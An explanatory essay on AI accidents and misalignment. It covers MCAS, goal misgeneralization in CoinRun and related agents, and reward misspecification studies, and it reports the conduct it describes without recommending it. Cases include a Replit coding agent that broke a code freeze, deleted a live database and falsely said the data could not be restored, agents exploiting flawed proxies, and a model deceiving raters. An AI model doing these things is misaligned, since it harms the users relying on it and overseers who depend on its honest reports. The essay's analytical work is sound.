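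But the shopper would switch to oranges on learning the truth, while MCAS had no way to detect its error, even though the evidence was on board. The second sensor showed a normal angle, and the instruments showed a plane flying fast and roughly level, which did not fit with a stall. A person trying to prevent a stall would have checked these readings. MCAS had a rule that connected one sensor to one motor, and would have followed it whatever the other instruments showed.

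Software this simple barely "tries" to do anything, like the program that recognizes handwritten digits. The goal is better attributed to Boeing's engineers, who were trying to build a plane that handled well but were wrong about how sensors fail and how pilots react, and built these errors into the plane. The crashes are good evidence that hundreds of people can die without any person or software pursuing a harmful goal. They are weaker evidence about how an aligned AI agent would behave, because a capable agent could have checked the other sensor.

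The history of MCAS also shows why it helps to distinguish a system's knowledge from its power. When Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds, it raised the most the software could move the stabilizer at one time from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, but still had it rely on a single sensor. After the crashes, Boeing redesigned MCAS to use more information and reduced its power over the stabilizer.

### A coding agent that deleted a database

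It makes more sense to ask what an AI agent was trying to do. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an app with a coding agent from the company Replit. He had declared a code freeze, meaning the agent was not to change anything without his permission. The agent still ran a command that wiped the app's live database, which held records on more than a thousand executives and more than a thousand companies. It then told Lemkin that he could not restore the data, but he did. Lemkin described this in public posts. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that the company would automatically keep test databases separate from live ones.

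When Lemkin asked what had happened, the agent wrote that it had panicked after its database queries came back empty. This explanation is poor evidence of the cause, because a language model asked to explain a failure will produce something plausible whether or not it describes what happened inside the model. This agent had also just been wrong about whether the data could be restored.

If the queries really did come back empty, the agent may have believed that the database was empty and the command harmless, which would make the deletion a mistake. That false belief could excuse the agent for deleting the data, but not for violating the freeze, which applied even if the database was empty.

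The agent probably broke the freeze for one of two reasons. It may have lost track of an instruction from earlier in a long conversation, which would be a lack of skill. Or its training may have taught it to put getting the app to work ahead of instructions that stand in the way, which would be a wrong goal, though a much less dramatic one than wanting to destroy data. Engineers could test which explanation is right by recreating the situation many times and repeating the freeze just before the agent chooses its command. An agent that had only forgotten the freeze should then stop, while one that went ahead would be disregarding it. A single incident can't show which explanation is right, but the breach looks more like disregard than the deletion does, because Lemkin had already told the agent what it needed to know.

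Replit's repair did not depend on the answer. An agent that cannot reach the live database cannot wipe it, whatever it believes or wants.

### How good intentions lead to harm

People give bigger jobs to more capable systems, so the expected loss can rise even as errors become rarer. If a system makes an error with probability $p$ on each task, and the error costs $L$, the expected loss per task is $pL$. Suppose a coding agent wipes a database once in 1,000 tasks but only works on test copies worth 100 dollars each. A better agent does so once in 100,000 tasks, so its owner lets it work on live data worth a million dollars. The error is a hundred times rarer, but the expected loss has risen from 10 cents to 10 dollars per task.

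How much greater capability helps or hurts depends on the kind of error. It should help most with false beliefs, such as the one a pilot would have formed by trusting the faulty sensor, because a more capable system compares its sources and notices when they conflict. It will still be wrong when all its sources fail in the same way, and the more it controls, the more damage it can do before anybody notices.

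A system with the right goal can also misread what people want. The designers of MCAS assumed that a pilot who used the trim switch would hold it until the plane was fully back in balance, so the software treated the release of the switch as the end of the correction and started over. An AI that understood people would have taken twenty corrections in six minutes as a sign that the pilots wanted it to stop. Capability should greatly reduce this kind of error, because working out what people want is a skill. But a system that nearly always guesses right has less reason to ask people what they want, and they have less reason to check what it does.

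Greater capability should reduce familiar side effects but may produce more new ones, with higher stakes. Suppose a hospital agent meant to shorten waiting times moves two nurses to the clinic, without knowing that they also watched over patients who were likely to fall. A more capable agent would probably find this out first. But more capable systems also do things nobody has done before, so there are no records of the consequences. An example is a fusion power plant that makes nuclear weapons easier to build.

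An aligned AI might also build a misaligned successor by accident. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a risk report on the company's model Claude Mythos Preview, describes one way training can go wrong unintentionally. Each training example looks harmless, but the collection is unbalanced and teaches a bad habit. Suppose an AI has to write examples that teach a new model to refuse dangerous requests. If it writes thousands of refusals and too few helpful answers, the new model may refuse harmless requests as well. The same kind of mistake could cause an intent failure by giving a much more powerful model a seriously wrong goal. Anthropic was already using Mythos Preview for data generation and model training in April 2026. A more capable AI should make fewer such mistakes if its understanding of alignment keeps up with its skill at building models. Whether or not it does, each mistake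 could do more harm, because the AI's successors will be more powerful too.

Greater capability seems least likely to help with Wei Dai's worry that helpful AIs could corrupt human values. He extends his comparison with machine learning to adversarial examples, such as pictures altered slightly to fool an image classifier. Dai suspects that people judge sensibly only in a small region of possible situations. An AI that sincerely searches for what people like best, or for the arguments they find most convincing, could lead them out of that region. For example, someone might ask an assistant what they owe to strangers. In trying to help, it might wrongly conclude that they owe nothing, with an argument they cannot refute.

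Rohin Shah thought the comparison was weaker than it seems. Image classifiers fail on pictures very close to their training data, whereas human reasoning has coped with environments far from the one it evolved in. People can also notice that a situation is strange and stop to think. Dai agreed that reasoning and intuition check each other, but pointed out that both can be wrong in the same direction and that cults already exploit this. He doubted that the check would protect people against a far better persuader.

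Another reader asked how values could be wrong at all, since alignment is judged against them. One answer compares what a person thinks now with what they would think after plenty of time and discussion with friends, but this relies on the same idealized "wants" that Christiano left unspecified. None of these claims is based on experiments. Still, capability might not solve the problem, because an assistant that understands the danger better may also be more persuasive when it is wrong.

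Dai also worried about people deliberately using AIs to manipulate others. He thought attackers would have an advantage because they can easily measure whether they have changed a target's mind, whereas a defender has to distinguish manipulation from useful information. Such an attack would be misuse, but an aligned assistant that could not tell manipulation from useful information would not protect its user from it.

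### How companies separate mistakes from misalignment

Anthropic's risk report covers actions that go against Claude's constitution, the document that sets out how the company wants its models to behave, and other actions that are self-evidently undesirable. It counts these actions as misaligned even when the model increased risk only as an unintended side effect, but it excludes "honest mistakes" and intentional misuse. By this standard, breaking a code freeze looks more like a misaligned action than an honest mistake, whatever the agent believed about the database.

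In the Google DeepMind paper, Shah and colleagues define mistakes partly by what the system knew, and limit them to cases where a short sequence of outputs directly causes harm. This leaves out accidents in which the harm is gradual or indirect. For example, if years of helpful conversations slowly corrupted people's values, no single answer would have done the damage. That might fit better under what the paper calls structural risks, in which harm arises from the interaction of many people, organizations or AI systems and no single one is at fault.

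Not every sincere false belief produces a mistake in the paper's sense, either. If training has taught a system to believe honestly that its developers are wrong and that some harmful action is good, Shah and colleagues call the system misaligned. This distinction is sensible because a false belief about what is good affects which goal a system pursues, while a false belief about a sensor affects how well it pursues its goal.

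The paper's remedies for mistakes also include keeping a system out of situations with extreme stakes and adding "shields" that check that its actions are safe. Boeing repaired the 737 MAX in a similar way. It gave MCAS a second sensor and less power, and added a monitor that detects and stops erroneous stabilizer commands. This supports the paper's view that ordinary safety engineering works against mistakes, at least once engineers know what went wrong.

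The 737 MAX case also shows how late a fix can come. The FAA sent pilots emergency instructions nine days after the Lion Air crash but did not ground the planes until 13 March 2019, three days after the second crash. Shah and colleagues could reply that their paper is about harm to humanity as a whole, and that 346 deaths fall far short of that. But they expect AI mistakes to be manageable partly because safety engineering has already made severe harm from human mistakes extremely unlikely. Engineers achieved much of that by studying smaller accidents, and they may not get that chance if an AI system's first serious mistake is a very large one.

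## CoinRun: an agent that kept its skills and pursued the wrong goal

The software on the 737 MAX did what its designers intended but acted on false information. A trained agent can instead see its surroundings correctly and act skilfully but pursue something its designers did not want. In *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Koch, Langosco and colleagues gave what they believed was the first explicit demonstration of this fault. They called it an objective robustness failure and later adopted the name "goal misgeneralization" from Shah and colleagues.

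### The coin at the end of the level

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a simple video game in the style of Sonic. A character starts at the far left of a level and has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a single coin at the far right. Hitting an obstacle kills the character, the level lasts at most 1,000 time steps, and the only reward comes from collecting the coin. A program generates the levels, so an agent can practise on a huge number of them and can't succeed by memorizing a few.

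Koch and colleagues trained an agent for 200 million time steps on 100,000 levels, all with the coin at the right-hand end. They tested it on levels where the coin was somewhere else but still within reach. The agent still dodged enemies and jumped over obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

The reward was correct throughout, because the agent earned it only for collecting coins. But in the training levels the coin was always at the end, so an agent pursuing either the coin or the end of the level would have earned the same reward. Koch and colleagues admit that it may seem unreasonable to expect the agent to infer that the coin was the goal, but they argue that this ambiguity is what makes the problem difficult.

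The agent still collected many coins, because it often ran into them on the way. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the experiment, and their trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels. A simple program they wrote for comparison, which only moved right and sometimes jumped, got it in 55.50%. They think the trained agent's small advantage came from avoiding monsters and lava. In one level, the trained agent jumped up and down against the right-hand wall with the coin visible behind it.

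In a neater test, Shah and colleagues made the coin invisible, and the agent's average reward hardly changed. An agent that was looking for the coin should have done much worse.

### What happened when the coin moved during training

Koch and colleagues also trained agents with the coin in a random place in 2, 3, 6 or 11% of the training levels. The larger this share was, the less often the agents ran past the coin in the test. Even a share of 2% cut these failures to about a third, although the agents died or got stuck somewhat more often. In the version by Shah and colleagues, placing the coin at random within the last fifth of each training level was enough to make the agent go for coins anywhere in the level.

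This failure is easy to fix once somebody knows about it. But the designers have to realize that the coin's position might matter, and a more complicated task has many more features that never vary in training.

Two maze experiments show how hard it can be to guess which goal an agent will learn. In one, Koch and colleagues trained an agent to find a piece of cheese that was always in the upper right corner. When they moved the cheese, the agent still went to the corner. In the other, the reward was a yellow gem in a random place. Given a choice between a yellow star and a red gem, the agent nearly always went to the star. Nothing in the training data favoured colour over shape, so the preference came from inductive bias, the tendency of a network and its learning algorithm to favour some solutions over others that fit the data equally well.

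### Keys and chests

The wrong goal matched the right one perfectly during training in CoinRun, but not in another of the team's experiments, where an agent moved around a maze containing keys and chests. The agent earned a reward only for opening chests, and opening each one used up a key.

In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests. The agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest, even though half of them were now worthless. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the keys it already had, which the game displays in a corner of the screen.

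Collecting a key never earned the agent a reward by itself. Koch and colleagues suggest that it learned to pursue keys partly because an agent comes across keys more often than rewards, which makes keys easier to learn from. Similarly, people who start saving money to buy things can go on saving when they have nothing left to buy.

### A wrong goal or a loss of skill

Most trained systems that fail in a new situation just stop working well. Langosco, Koch and colleagues illustrate this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* by changing the contrast of the image the CoinRun agent sees, so that its skills no longer carry over. Such an agent may not get the coin either, but it isn't pursuing a different goal.

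Shah and colleagues compare the two failures in a single agent. It moves around a three-dimensional world with obstacles and has to visit coloured spheres in the correct order, which it doesn't know at the start. In training it often had a partner bot that visited the spheres correctly, and it learned to follow the bot. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck in one place. When they instead gave it a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order, it steered expertly around the obstacles but kept following the partner despite repeated penalties, and did far worse than an agent that moved at random.

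Unlike the CoinRun agent, this agent could observe its own rewards, so it could in principle have noticed the penalties and tried another order. A lack of information therefore doesn't explain why it kept following.

Shah and colleagues define goal misgeneralization by three conditions, all of which apply to the new situation:

- The system is capable of achieving the intended goal.
- Its behaviour does not fit the intended goal.
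- Its behaviour does fit some other goal, one that also fitted its behaviour in training.

The capability condition rules out systems that would fail whatever goal they pursued. Koch and colleagues had required only that the agent act in a goal-directed way and earn little reward. Shah and colleagues count a system as capable of a task it isn't doing if it could be tuned to do the task well with little training compared with learning it from scratch. They call this definition provisional.

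The CoinRun agent seems to pass. Armstrong and colleagues work for a company with its own algorithm for such problems. The algorithm uses unlabelled pictures from the new levels to propose different things the reward might have been for, and a person picks the right one. After 100,000 further steps of training, compared with 200 million originally, their agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels. It also went back for coins that the standard agent ignored. It still missed the coin in more than a quarter of levels, and some of those failures may have come from a lack of skill.

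The definition covers language models too. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model, ten example conversations about sums such as *j + o − 6*. In each one, the computer asked for the values of the two unknown letters and then gave the answer. Gopher did well on sums with one or three unknowns. But when given 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it asked "What's 6?" before answering 8. It could do the arithmetic, but it behaved as if it had to ask at least one question first.

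### Why better predictions can make things worse

Ngo and colleagues describe a kind of planner in which a world model predicts results and a reward model scores them. Engineers can improve the world model without correcting the reward model. A real agent called PlaNet has both models and uses them to compare many possible sequences of actions.

Suppose a robot delivers parcels in an office building and can take one of three routes. People value each delivered parcel at one point and each broken vase at minus twenty. The robot was trained in a building without vases, so its reward model counts parcels correctly but ignores breakages.

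| Route | Parcels delivered | Vases broken | Value to people | Robot's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 6 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Lift | 8 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Gallery | 10 | 1 | −10 | 10 |

Let $q$ be the probability that the robot predicts the results of all three routes correctly. Otherwise it wrongly believes that the lift and the gallery are closed, and takes the corridor. A robot with the right reward model would choose the lift whenever it knew that it was open, but this robot chooses the gallery. The expected values to people are

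$$V_{\text{right}} = 6(1-q) + 8q = 6 + 2q, \qquad V_{\text{wrong}} = 6(1-q) - 10q = 6 - 16q.$$

If $q$ rises from 0.1 to 0.9, the robot with the right reward model improves from 6.2 to 7.8, while the robot with the wrong one falls from 4.4 to −8.4. Measured by its own reward model, the second robot improves from 6.4 to 9.6, and anyone who only counts parcels will also conclude that it has improved.

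The result depends on how much the reward model leaves out. If a vase is worth $c$ points, the second formula becomes $6 + (4-c)q$, so better predictions do harm only when $c$ is more than 4. When $c$ is less than 4, the extra parcels add more points than the robot's error loses.

The example also assumes that the reward model stays the same while the rest of the robot improves. A more capable network might learn a better reward model, a possibility Koch and colleagues list for cases where the true reward is hard to predict. But however capable the network, the robot could not learn what vases are worth if it never received any information about them.

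The agents in the coin and chest experiments did not have these separate parts, so the experiments don't test the argument directly. A different experiment by Shah and colleagues comes closer to showing the effect of greater skill. An agent received rewards for chopping down trees, which grew back faster when more of them were standing. While the agent was clumsy, chopping faster always brought more reward. Once it became skilled, it usually cut down every tree and then received almost no reward for a long time, until it learned to leave some standing. When the researchers set the slowest rate of regrowth to zero, the trees never came back. The agent's growing skill created this new situation, since nobody had changed its environment between training and testing.

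### Did the agent learn a goal or a habit?

In *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, Hadshar (2023) found the evidence for goal misgeneralization weak. One of her reasons was that the experiments show only behaviour, which isn't enough to conclude that an agent has learned a goal. Victoria Krakovna, who worked on the paper by Shah and colleagues, made a similar point in an interview that Hadshar quotes: "Maybe it's just following the wrong heuristic or something."

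"Habit" may well be a better word than "goal" for what the CoinRun agent learned. The agent's network has two outputs, an actor that chooses the next move and a critic that estimates how much reward is still to come. Koch and colleagues found that the critic gave high values to the end of the level and that the presence of a coin made no noticeable difference, so the high values seemed to be for the wall at the end. They then made the wall passable. An agent whose goal was to be at the wall should have stopped there, but all 114 times the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right.

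"Move right and stay alive" describes the agent's behavior better than "reach the end". Koch and colleagues suspect that the agent learned this policy because it is very simple. The maze agent is a more convincing example of an agent with a goal, because it had to find its way to the same corner through many different mazes. Just moving up and to the right would have left it in a dead end.

The same team tried to make the distinction exact by calculating the probability that a path came from an agent with a goal rather than a device that reacts to whatever is in front of it. In a small grid, the calculation gave a probability of 0.9999 for paths that led reliably to the wrong place and about 0.07 for paths that wandered at random until they met a memorized route. But the researchers had constructed these paths by hand, and they say the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

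An accident can be just as bad if a habit rather than a goal causes it, and Hadshar herself suggests that a capable system which behaves as if it had the wrong goal is misaligned for practical purposes. But the distinction matters for the argument about planning. A robot that plans to deliver parcels will use better knowledge of the building to deliver more of them, while an agent that just moves right has no use for such knowledge. The CoinRun result is therefore good evidence that an agent can keep its skills in a new situation without pursuing the intended goal, but much weaker evidence that the problem grows with capability.

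### Wrong goals outside the laboratory

Hadshar also points out that a wrong goal often looks like a lack of skill. Her example is a program that learned to identify skin cancer from photographs. Many of the pictures of cancers included a ruler, and the program became more likely to call a spot malignant if there was a ruler beside it. The program could be described as skilled at detecting rulers, but a hospital would see that it was bad at detecting cancer and probably wouldn't use it. Hadshar found no case of goal misgeneralization that had harmed anyone in the real world.

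In a simulation, researchers can check whether a failing agent has lost its skills or is using them to pursue the wrong goal. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) scores each trained agent twice, once on the true goal and once on a proxy goal that played no part in its training. Agents that did badly on the true goal tended to do well on the proxy, so they had kept enough skill to pursue a goal. This check is harder to run on a commercial system because nobody has a list of the goals it might have learned.

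Hadshar's point about hospitals applies only to failures that show up before people start to rely on a system. Shah and colleagues imagine an assistant that learned to organize Alice's social life before the COVID-19 pandemic, when she always met her friends in restaurants. It would have passed any test its designers were likely to think of. If it had learned to book restaurants rather than to arrange what Alice wanted, the error would have appeared only when the pandemic began. A capable assistant might then try to talk her out of a video call, perhaps with false claims about the risk of infection.

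Shah and colleagues also discuss a possible real case. InstructGPT, an early language model that OpenAI trained with human feedback to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice on how to steal from a grocery store. Perhaps its training contained few harmful questions, and it learned to give informative answers to everything. But OpenAI had told the people who rated its answers to put helpfulness first, so they may have rewarded answers like this one. In that case, the model generalized correctly from a flawed reward. The researchers could not determine which explanation was right, even after asking one of InstructGPT's developers.

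In InstructGPT, a goal also carried over as the designers would have wished. Ngo and colleagues note that it learned to follow instructions in English and then followed them in French. Experiments designed to produce a failure don't measure how often training goes wrong, and Shah and colleagues say this about many of their own.

### What newer work found in language models

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still uses the coin experiment to explain goal misgeneralization. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, published later that year, reports a close equivalent in language models. The models trained on multiple-choice questions whose correct answer was always A, so choosing A earned the same reward as choosing the correct answer, just as reaching the end earned the same reward as reaching the coin. The models learned to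 choose answers by position, and this also changed how they answered kinds of questions they had not been trained on. Further training with the correct answers in varied positions reversed the change, but unevenly.

Keys can distract language models too. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* describes an agent that moved around a grid towards a goal stated in its instructions. It reliably fetched a key when it needed one to reach the goal. But keys also influenced its behaviour when they were useless, including on a grid with no door and on one where only one of two equally short paths had a key. The researchers suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. This failure is milder than the one in the chest experiment, where the older agent learned about keys from its rewards. The language model probably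 picked up the association from text before anyone gave it the task.

Other work has found a much broader change, called emergent misalignment. Developers train a model further on a narrow set of examples, such as harmful advice, and it starts to behave badly on unrelated subjects. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) groups this with goal misgeneralization, because in both cases a model generalizes in a way nobody intended. But the model trained on harmful advice learned from bad examples, whereas the CoinRun agent never received a wrong reward. Emergent misalignment is therefore stronger evidence that training can affect a model's behavior on unrelated subjects than that correct training can produce a wrong goal.

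For honesty, the ambiguity in CoinRun has an especially awkward counterpart. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) defines the ambiguity exactly. Let $U$ be the training objective and $\tilde{U}$ some other objective, and write $\Pi^*_\sigma(U)$ for the set of policies that are optimal for $U$ in situation $\sigma$. Training is ambiguous between the two if

$$\Pi^*_\sigma(U) = \Pi^*_\sigma(\tilde{U}) \quad \text{for every } \sigma \text{ in training.}$$

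The paper proves that many training methods may then produce an agent that pursues $\tilde{U}$ in new situations. For example, suppose people reward a model for answers they judge to be true, and their judgments in training are always correct. A model that reports what it believes and a model that predicts what the judges will say earn the same reward. The two models would give different answers to a question that the judges get wrong, and the judges would prefer the second model's answer.

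The theorem proves that this can happen but doesn't establish how likely it is. In CoinRun, moving the coin in a few levels was enough to tell the two goals apart. To do the same for honesty, designers would need questions that the judges get wrong and someone who knows the right answers. Such questions are easy to find when a weak model answers simple ones, but harder when the model knows more than anyone who could check it.

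## Simulations in which more capable agents did worse on the real objective

In the CoinRun experiments the reward was correct, and the researchers changed the levels rather than the agent's abilities. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) instead trained agents of varying capability on deliberately flawed proxy rewards and measured their performance on the real objective. The more capable agents often scored higher on the proxy and lower on the real objective.

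In each experiment, the researchers chose two reward functions. They trained the agent on one, the proxy, and used the other, the "true reward", only to score the resulting behaviour. The true reward is therefore the researchers' own definition of what the designers wanted.

### The four environments

The first environment simulates highway traffic. A model of human driving controls most of the cars, and the agent controls the acceleration of the rest. It sees the positions and speeds of its own cars and of those directly in front of and behind them. The second simulates a COVID-19 outbreak in a population based on Austin, Texas. The agent can raise, lower or keep the level of restrictions. It sees daily test results but not the true number of infections.

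The third environment is the Atari game *River Raid*, in which the agent flies a plane along a river and shoots at enemies. In the fourth, the agent gives insulin to a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes. Every five minutes it chooses a dose based on the glucose readings and doses from the previous four hours.

Pan and colleagues wrote nine flawed proxies for these environments. They trained neural networks on each proxy, varying the number of weights by a factor of a hundred or more.

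| Environment | Flaw in the proxy | Did larger networks get less true reward? | Was the change sudden? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalizes acceleration too little | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalizes lane changes too little | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Rewards high average speed, not short journeys | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| Pandemic | Gives too little weight to health | No | No |
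| Pandemic | Ignores political cost | Yes | Yes |
| *River Raid* | Gives too little weight to smooth movement | No | No |
| *River Raid* | Penalizes shooting | No | No |
| Insulin | Measures health risk, not the cost of treatment | Yes | No |

Larger networks did worse on the true reward in five of the nine cases, and in four of those five the change was sudden.

### The traffic example

In the clearest case, cars from an on-ramp have to merge onto a busy highway. The designers want short commutes, but the proxy rewards a high average speed across all the cars. This seems reasonable, since faster traffic usually gets people home sooner.

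Agents with small networks learned to merge onto the highway, which slightly slowed the traffic already on it. Agents with larger networks found that they could get more reward by stopping on the ramp and never merging. The cars on the highway no longer had to slow down, and they far outnumbered the cars on the ramp, so the average speed rose. But the average commute became much longer because the people on the ramp were stuck.

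A made-up example shows how the average speed can rise while the average journey gets longer. Suppose one car in ten is on the ramp. If it merges, all ten cars travel at 20 metres per second and cover a kilometre in 50 seconds. If it stops, the other nine travel at 25 metres per second and take 40 seconds. Stopping raises the average speed, which is the proxy, from 20 to 22.5 metres per second, or about 12 percent. But if the tenth car is still waiting after ten minutes, the average journey time has already reached 96 seconds and is still rising.

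In general, let $f$ be the share of cars on the ramp, $v_m$ the average speed when they merge, and $v_b$ the speed on the highway when they don't. Stopping earns more than merging if

$$(1-f)\,v_b > v_m.$$

At the speeds above, this is true whenever fewer than 20 percent of the cars are on the ramp. The flaw in the proxy therefore does a lot of harm on some roads and none on others.

It isn't certain why only the larger networks found this strategy. *Emergent Deception and Emergent Optimization* (Steinhardt, 2023) gives the general reason that a stronger optimizer chooses from a richer set of policies and so is more likely to find one that exploits the reward. In the traffic example, a car that stops lowers the average speed at first, and the benefit comes later, through other cars. A small network may have trouble learning such an indirect connection.

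The agent had no information about commute times, in its reward or anywhere else, and it did what its training rewarded. In the terms used for the cleaning robot, this is a failure of outer alignment.

A designer who tested the proxy in advance might well have approved it. Pan and colleagues checked whether their proxies were bad measures by calculating the correlation between the proxy and the true reward over repeated runs of the same agent. The correlation was usually positive and fairly high, even for agents that had learned to exploit the proxy, and it was higher for agents from very early in training than for fully trained ones.

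### Other ways of making an agent more capable

Pan and colleagues varied three other things, each in only one environment. In *River Raid* they varied the training time, using the proxy that gave too little weight to smooth movement. The proxy and the true reward rose together at first, but the true reward fell with further training. The table compares only networks of different sizes, so it counts this proxy as harmless.

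The traffic experiment varied how finely the agent could control its cars by rounding each acceleration more or less coarsely. Finer control lowered the true reward but left the proxy reward about the same. In the pandemic simulation, testing more of the population reduced the noise in what the agent observed. The proxy reward again barely changed, and the true reward fell slightly.

These last two results are weaker evidence than the results on network size, because an agent that gets better at pursuing a wrong objective should earn a higher proxy score, and these agents did not. The results do show that better equipment can change which of several equally rewarded strategies an agent adopts, and that people may like the new strategy less.

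### Phase transitions

The researchers borrowed the term "phase transition" from physics, where it describes changes such as water freezing. They use it for a capability threshold at which an agent's behavior changes in kind and the true reward drops sharply. Parking on the ramp, for example, is a different strategy from merging, and an agent does not arrive at it by gradually getting better at merging.

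This makes it risky to predict a strong system's behaviour from tests on weaker ones. Suppose engineers train a series of traffic agents, each larger than the last, and all of them merge. As the agents get better at merging, average speed rises and commutes get shorter. A curve fitted to these results will predict that the next agent will do better still. The engineers have no data on the parking strategy because none of their agents has used it, and more measurements from small agents would make the curve more precise without correcting its prediction.

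Steinhardt uses a simple calculation to show how a smooth increase in skill can produce a sudden change in behaviour. Suppose people rate a model's answers from 1 to 7. A good honest answer gets 6, a deceptive answer gets 6.5 if nobody notices, and a deceptive answer that somebody catches gets 1. If the model can deceive people with probability $p$, deception pays when

$$6.5p + 1(1-p) > 6,$$

which means that $p$ has to be above about 0.91. A model that would succeed 90 percent of the time has no reason to deceive anyone, while one that would succeed 92 percent of the time has a reason to do it always. The skill has grown by two percentage points, and the rate of deception has gone from zero to one hundred percent.

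Steinhardt adds that the real change would be less abrupt, because some questions are easier to deceive people about than others. The model would start by deceiving people about those, then move on to the rest as it improved. Some of the transitions in the simulations may also be more gradual than they appear, since the study tried only a limited number of network sizes and a steep slope between two of them would look like a sudden jump. Steinhardt also cites experiments by Gao and colleagues in which the over-optimization of a learned reward followed smooth curves, so the change is not always sudden.

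Later work suggests that engineers can sometimes predict these changes. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (*SimHack*, 2026) studied language models that learn to program by reinforcement learning in environments with known loopholes. They wanted to predict the first training step at which a model exploits a loophole in at least half of its attempts. The rate of exploitation at the start of training predicted this poorly, since some models that rarely cheated at first soon cheated most of the time.

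One simulator tracks, for each programming problem, the probabilities that a model will solve it properly, cheat or do something else. It was fitted to ten training runs of a model with 0.6 billion parameters, then used to predict the typical training step at which cheating would take over in a model with 4 billion. Its predictions were off by 11.3 percent on average. Estimates based on five real training runs of the larger model were off by 23.5 percent.

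This is an advance, but the simulator already had examples of the smaller model exploiting the loopholes, and the researchers had a detector for the cheating. It is easier to predict when a larger model will start using a known exploit than to predict that it will find a new one. To predict the failure in the traffic case, the engineers would have needed a simulator with a category for parking on the ramp.

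### Detecting the change

People who can't predict a phase transition might still notice one when it happens. Pan and colleagues built a test for this, called Polynomaly, in the traffic and pandemic environments. A detector is given a trusted policy that performs moderately well and an unknown policy, and must judge whether the unknown one is behaving unacceptably. Their own detectors compared the probabilities the two policies assigned to different actions, and flagged the unknown policy when they differed greatly.

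One way to score a detector is to measure how often it rates a randomly chosen unacceptable policy as more suspicious than a randomly chosen acceptable one. Guessing would score 50 percent and a perfect detector 100. Every detector the researchers tried scored below 60 percent on at least one task, although some did well on others. The researchers offered them only as a starting point.

Detecting a bad policy by comparing it with a trusted one is difficult because a policy can also differ by being better, and because small differences in action can add up. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) describes an agent in the insulin environment that gave doses only slightly smaller than those of a safe policy, but over time the patient's glucose went far outside the healthy range. A detector that compares doses might miss this, while one that compares glucose levels would not.

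Laidlaw and colleagues used this idea in training rather than detection, penalizing an agent for reaching situations that a reasonable reference policy would rarely reach. A car waiting forever on a ramp is one such situation, since human drivers almost never do this. In all three environments they took from the earlier study, agents trained with the best version of this penalty did better on the true reward than the reference policy. Penalizing unusual actions rather than unusual situations worked in traffic but brought almost no improvement in the pandemic or insulin environments. Both methods need a reference policy that already behaves acceptably, which may not exist for a task that nobody has done before.

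### When greater capability did no harm

In four of the nine cases, larger networks did not do worse on the true reward. One reason is that the same skills can raise both the proxy reward and the true reward. When the *River Raid* proxy penalized shooting, for example, larger networks became better at dodging. They fired less but survived longer, and the game gives points for getting further along the river, so their true score rose too. Some agents in this environment found a bug that stopped the plane at the start of the level, where it could survive without firing, but this did not make larger networks worse overall.

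The kind of flaw also seems to matter. Four of the proxies included everything in the true reward but gave something the wrong weight, and larger networks did worse with only one of these, the one on lane changes. Another four measured the wrong thing, left something out or added something irrelevant, and larger networks did worse with three of them. They also did worse with the proxy that measured speed only near the merge.

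A likely explanation is that an underweighted penalty still limits an agent. If the proxy counts infections at half their proper weight, a policy that lets infections soar still loses a lot of reward, whereas if the proxy ignores political effects, public anger never lowers the agent's score. But nine cases are too few to establish this, and the lane-change proxy shows that a penalty can be too small to help. The most important factor is whether the agent can reach a strategy that scores higher on the proxy and much lower on the true reward.

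In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) measured how often this happens in a much larger number of cases. They generated small artificial decision problems, such as crossing a grid, and paired random true rewards with proxies that differed from them by varying amounts. They then increased how hard the agent optimized the proxy. In 19.3 percent of their experiments, the true reward rose and later fell, an effect they call "common (albeit not universal)". It was less severe for agents that gave most weight to immediate rewards, which fits the traffic example, where the benefit of stopping comes later.

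Neither 19.3 percent nor five out of nine is an estimate of how often real systems will go wrong. Engineers don't choose rewards at random, and Pan and colleagues wrote their proxies to study reward hacking.

### How bad were the results?

The harm is clearest in the traffic example, because no driver wants to wait on a ramp indefinitely. The other two environments where larger networks did worse are more debatable.

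In the pandemic simulation, larger networks imposed restrictions earlier, before there were clear signs of an outbreak. On average, this kept both intensive care use and the level of restrictions low. The true reward fell because it also penalized the political damage from acting so early. Some governments would accept that damage and might consider the larger network's policy better.

In the insulin simulation, larger networks reduced the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. The researchers defined the true reward as the cost to a patient who cannot afford the safest treatment, and assumed that a unit of insulin cost \$0.32 and an emergency visit \$1,350. At these prices, avoiding one visit saves money only if it takes fewer than about 4,200 extra units of insulin. The larger networks' treatment cost more overall, so the researchers counted it as worse, though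 it was better for the patient's health.

Laidlaw and colleagues swapped the two rewards in this environment, so that health was the true reward and the proxy prioritized saving money. They retrained agents in all three environments and compared them with policies based on ordinary practice, such as a model of human driving. Numbers closer to zero are better.

| True reward | Ordinary practice | Agent trained on the proxy | Agent trained on the true reward |
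|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −2.65 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −43.4 |

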